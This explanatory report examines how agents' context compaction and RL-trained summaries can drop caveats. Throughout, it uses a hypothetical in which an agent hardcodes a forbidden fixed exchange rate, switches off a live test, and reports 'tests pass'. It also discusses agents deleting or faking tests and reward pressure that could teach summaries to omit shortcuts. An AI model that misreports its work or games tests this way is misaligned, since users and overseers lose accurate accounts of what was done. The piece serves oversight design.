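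The check seems to account for the higher success rates. When the researchers ran the compactor in the background without the judge, bug fixing was faster but only about as successful as with ordinary compaction. However, the harness compacted the bug-fixing runs at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, compared with 150,000 in Anthropic's server-side default.

Slipstream could catch a lost rule if the agent was about to apply it. In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove them everywhere. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, so its next steps would have contradicted the summary.

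A shortcut that the agent has stopped thinking about is different. In the invoicing example, suppose the agent has just written `get_rate()` with its fixed 0.92 and starts on the revenue report while the compactor works. The judge's prompt would lead to roughly these scores for two possible summaries:

| | "Conversion done. Open: revenue report." | "Conversion uses a fixed 0.92. Open: connect live rates; revenue report." |
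|---|---|---|
| Plan alignment | 10, because the agent is working on the only open item | 7 to 9, if the judge considers the live rates more important than the report |
| Information preservation | 10, because the agent has used no fact that is missing | 10 |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted, with a slightly lower score |

These scores are inferred from the prompt's wording, and a real judge might score them differently. The judge would probably accept both summaries, so it wouldn't penalize the honest one, but it would have no reason to reject the other.

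Averaging the two scores also makes the check lenient. A summary that scores 10 for plan alignment passes with only 4 for information preservation, which on the prompt's scale means some key information is missing.

The researchers also measured how soon compaction errors appeared in the agent's behavior. In web research, 97% first appeared in the next step, and in bug fixing, 88% appeared within three steps. These figures can include only errors that eventually changed what the agent did. If the agent never returns to the fixed rate, for example, the missing caveat would not count as an error.

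To find an earlier shortcut, the judge would need more than the new steps. Together with the summary, those steps are only about 4% to 7% as long as the original history. The harness could give the judge a list of failed commands and skipped tests, or a monitor that follows the trajectory could flag them before compaction.

### Deleting finished work instead of summarizing it

Semenov and Dorofeev's agent divides its history into episodes by calling a tool named `delimiter`, instead of using a compactor. It gathers information in exploratory episodes, for example by reading files, and makes changes in action episodes, for example by editing files. When it starts an action episode, it names the exploratory episodes it relies on.

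Once the history exceeds a token limit, the deletion rule starts with the oldest closed action episode. It keeps an exploratory episode until every action episode that relies on it has been deleted. It never deletes open episodes or the user's messages.

Semenov and Dorofeev tested the rule by giving GPT-5.4 all the tasks in a benchmark one after another in a single session, with a limit of 80,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran each task in a fresh session. The longest test used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent processed more than 80 million tokens, at about $55 per run.

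| Benchmark | Single session with deletion | Fresh session for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (5 runs) | 68.25% | 68.40% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 50 bug fixes (3 runs) | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery-Bench, recovery from earlier mistakes (3 runs) | 66.80% | 69.75% |
| LongCLI-Bench, long command-line tasks (3 runs) | 20.00% | 20.00% |

The agent did about as well in one long session as in many short ones. But the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench are independent, so an agent that had forgotten the first 88 would do no worse on the last. The result shows that earlier work didn't interfere with later tasks, but not that the agent kept what it needed from that work.

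A smaller case study compared one run of the deletion rule with one of ordinary compaction on each of three software projects, using tasks that build on each other. On the Linux kernel, the agent had to add a new function and then make its output available through a file. With the deletion rule, the agent still had the details of the code from the first task, while with compaction it had only a prose description and had to explore the code again. Both runs completed the first three of four tasks and struggled with the fourth, where the agent using the deletion rule got stuck in a loop until a person helped. The deletion rule cost 23% less.

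The rule depends on accurate labels. If the agent labels an exploratory episode as an action, or doesn't name an episode it relies on, the harness may delete information the agent still needs.

The labels also don't show whether the agent finished the work or took a shortcut. To close an action episode, the agent sends only `{"action":"end"}`, and the tool rejects any description, so the call is the same whether the agent tested the work, faked it or gave up. In the invoicing project, the agent would open an episode for currency conversion, receive the rejection from the rate service, write `return 0.92` and close the episode. When the context filled up, the harness would eventually remove the whole episode, including any caveat the agent wrote in it.

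Even so, the later agent would be in a better position than the day-three agent in the original example. It would have the user's own words, "Don't use fixed rates", and no note claiming that conversion works, so it could recognize the problem if it opened `rates.py`.

The agent could also call the service again and receive the same rejection. This kind of recovery happened when Semenov and Dorofeev lowered the limit to about 50,000 tokens. The harness deleted material the agent still needed, so the agent explored the same code again. Its accuracy held up, though tasks took up to twice as long. But that agent recovered the information because it needed it to continue, whereas an agent building the revenue report can finish without looking at `get_rate()`.

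A careful agent could preserve the caveat by recording it in an exploratory episode, because the agent must describe what it learned when it closes one. By design, that description outlasts the rest of the episode. The method could also preserve caveats more reliably if the tool required a short status, such as "live test skipped", when the agent closed an action episode.

### How training rewards reach the summary

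In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely. This can improve summaries if training applies some of the reward to the summary text. Three methods apply it in different ways.

| Method | Model that learns | What determines the reward for a summary or edit |
|---|---|---|
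| CompactionRL | The agent, which also writes its own summaries | Whether the agent completed the task |
| RECAP | The agent, which also writes its own summaries | Whether the agent completed the task, and how little the summary changed its next steps |
| AdaCoM | A separate small model that edits the agent's context | Whether the final answer was correct, plus small bonuses and penalties along the way |

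*CompactionRL* gives every part of an attempt the same final reward, including the summaries. Its developers chose not to grade summaries separately, because hand-written criteria might not match what the agent needs later. Early summaries receive less credit than late ones:

credit = (γλ)^*N* × *A*

Here *A* estimates how much better the attempt went than expected, *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote after the summary, and γλ is a number slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 5,000 tokens would receive 61% of the full credit.

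The developers tested the method on the open model GLM-4.5-Air. With compaction on before and after training, its success rate rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When they trained the model on compacted runs but gave its summaries no credit, it reached 64.5% and 21.7%. Summaries became longer over training when they received credit and shorter when they didn't. Longer summaries have more room for caveats, though the reward doesn't require any.

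Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token that it writes, the training software compares how likely that token was given the summary with how likely it would have been given the full history. The summary's extra reward is the average of

log P(token | full history) − log P(token | summary).

Suppose the agent calls `get_rate()` without checking it. If that call was 90% likely given a summary that omits the caveat, but only 30% likely given the full history, which includes it, the term is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, which lowers the summary's reward. If the call was 90% likely either way, the term is zero.

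The test used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a context window of 32,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, the success rate was 40.7% without training, 58.2% with a task reward alone and 62.8% with RECAP. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 45.8%, 46.8% and 51.1%. RECAP's BrowseComp-Plus scores varied by 3.9 points (one standard deviation) between evaluation runs, so its advantage over the task reward alone is less certain there. RECAP adds a reward for summaries and also trains the agent to act as it would have with the full history. Adding only the summary reward to the task reward was less effective than the full method, with success rates of 56.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, lower than with the task reward alone, and 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher.

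RECAP preserves whatever the agent would have done with its full history. It therefore penalizes a summary that drops the caveat if the agent would have gone back to connect the live service, but not if the agent would have written "All tests pass" anyway.

The comparison also ends at the next compaction, and Jiang and colleagues don't pass a signal from later work back to earlier summaries. If a caveat would first affect the agent's behavior in the final report, five compactions later, the extra reward doesn't encourage the agent to keep it in the first four summaries. The task reward still covers the whole run, but it depends on the final result.

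*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaCoM, which manages an agent's context without changing the agent. Before each step, a manager model with four billion parameters can delete, rewrite or merge any messages in the context. In training on BrowseComp-Plus, the manager's main reward comes from a judge model's comparison of the agent's final answer with the correct one. The reward falls if the context gets too long, an edit is invalid or the agent repeats the same tool call, and it rises if the agent's next search finds a useful document.

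Average accuracy across four agents on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 24.2% to 33.6%, but was 22.0% with an untrained manager. The gain ranged from under 3 percentage points for GLM-4.5-Air to nearly 18 for Kimi-K2-Instruct.

The trained managers often kept a note directly below the user's question, listing the requirements, unresolved points, rejected candidates and failed searches. Yi and colleagues had not told them what to record. In one case, a manager kept a heading for claims pending verification, which is a suitable place for caveats.

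AdaCoM also creates a new way to lose a caveat. The manager for DeepSeek-V3 often removed search results before the agent had seen them. If a manager removed the rate service's rejection this way, the agent would have nothing to write a caveat about. Yi and colleagues tested only search and research tasks, so it isn't known whether a manager trained on coding would keep such errors.

### Whether a reward for passing discourages caveats

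A reward for passing the final check might teach a model to leave caveats out. The check doesn't cover the summary, so a caveat increases the reward only if it helps the agent pass. A caveat can reduce the reward if it leads the agent to spend its remaining steps on a problem the check would not have detected.

This is an inference from how the rewards work. The papers on CompactionRL, RECAP and AdaCoM don't report whether training made summaries more or less likely to disclose shortcuts.

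The direction of the pressure depends on whether the final check can detect the shortcut. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent that doesn't know about the fixed rate always leaves it in place and finishes the rest of the project in 90% of attempts. An agent that receives the caveat tries to connect the live service in half of its attempts, and in those it finishes everything 60% of the time and otherwise runs out of steps. In the other half, it behaves like the agent without the caveat.

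| | Passes without the caveat | Passes with the caveat |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts the fixed rate | 90% | 75% |
| The check detects the fixed rate | 0% | 30% |

Training favors summaries that keep the caveat if the check detects the fixed rate, and summaries that drop it otherwise. The notes that AdaCoM's managers learned to write fit the first case, because a plausible guess earns no reward when the judge has the right answer. Software tests are often weaker checks, since a program can pass them without doing everything the user asked.

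Training in CompactionRL helped summaries preserve the task's requirements and the current state of the work more than it helped them preserve information about failures. A reward that gives little credit for admitting failures could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the scores come from only 79 tasks. If training had strongly discouraged caveats, the score for failures would have fallen, and it did not.

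The developers also examined the faults in the weaker summaries. One recurring fault was a premature claim that the work was complete, based on passing tests, when the program still violated an explicit requirement. "Currency conversion done, tests pass" would be an example. The paper doesn't give the number of such claims before and after training.

OpenAI found that better grading reduced the number of summaries encouraging deception during training, which also suggests that the reward matters. But those summaries contained instructions to deceive, and better grading might affect summaries that leave out a caveat differently.

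A developer could reward disclosure, for example by having the harness check whether the summary lists every skipped test in the harness's log. CompactionRL avoided grading summaries separately because the criteria might not match what the agent needs. This objection is weaker for caveats, since the reviewer needs them even when the agent doesn't. But the model could learn to list every skipped test and omit shortcuts that the log doesn't record.

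### A ledger entry that keeps the caveat

A ledger is a list of claims about the work, with the evidence for each, that the harness stores outside the summary. Like the rules in Chen's constraint pinning, its entries would return word for word after every compaction. An entry for the invoicing shortcut could look like this:

```text
item:         Invoice total in euros
user's words: "Show invoice totals in euros, using live rates from
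              the rate service. Don't use fixed rates."
claim:        Invoices show a euro total. Live rates NOT connected.
evidence:     rates.py: get_rate() returns 0.92
              log 0412: rate service rejected call, no access key
command run:  pytest tests/test_rates.py (version 3f2a91c)
              1 passed, 1 skipped
skipped:      test_live_rate, switched off by the agent
verified by:  nobody except the session that wrote the code
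```

This entry is an untested illustration. It prevents the rewording that hid the shortcut in the original example. No compactor can turn "1 skipped" into "tests pass", and the user's rule is next to the code that breaks it. The log reference is useful only if the harness saves the full history to disk.

The entry takes roughly 200 tokens, so twenty entries would take about 4,000. That is 2% of a 200,000-token window, but an eighth of RECAP's 32,000-token window. It is also several times the length of RECAP's summaries, which averaged about 700 tokens in web research and 1,000 in bug fixing. The harness resends the ledger with every tool call, which adds up to 1.2 million tokens over 300 calls, though providers discount most of the repeated text.

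A full ledger for a project with 200 features, like Anthropic's copy of claude.ai, would take about 40,000 tokens. The harness could leave verified entries on disk and keep only the others in the context. It could also shorten each entry to a line of about 25 tokens, such as "Euro totals: fixed 0.92, user forbade this, live test skipped, unverified", so that all 200 would take about 5,000 tokens.

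The ledger is only as honest as whoever fills in each field, so the harness should fill in as many as it can.

| Field | Who should fill it in | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | The harness, by copying the message | The harness attaches the wrong message or misses a later change |
| Claim | The agent | The agent leaves out the fixed rate |
| Evidence | The agent chooses it; the harness copies it from the files and log | The agent picks only favorable results |
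| Command run | The harness | The agent runs a command that avoids the faulty part |
| Skipped | The harness, from the test output | The agent deletes the test, so nothing appears as skipped |
| Verified by | The harness, with the name of the session or person that ran the check | The verifier reads the entry but doesn't run the program |

Even if the day-one agent wrote only "Currency conversion done" as its claim, the entry would still show the skipped test and the user's rule. This protects against careless agents and some dishonest ones. To detect a deleted test, the harness would have to compare the current list of tests with an earlier one.

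An agent could also replace the live test with one that sends the program a made-up reply, and the ledger would then show two passing tests and nothing skipped. To catch this, someone other than the agent, such as a separate evaluator like Rajasekaran's, would have to run the program and compare its rate with the real service's. That check requires the access key that the agent never had.
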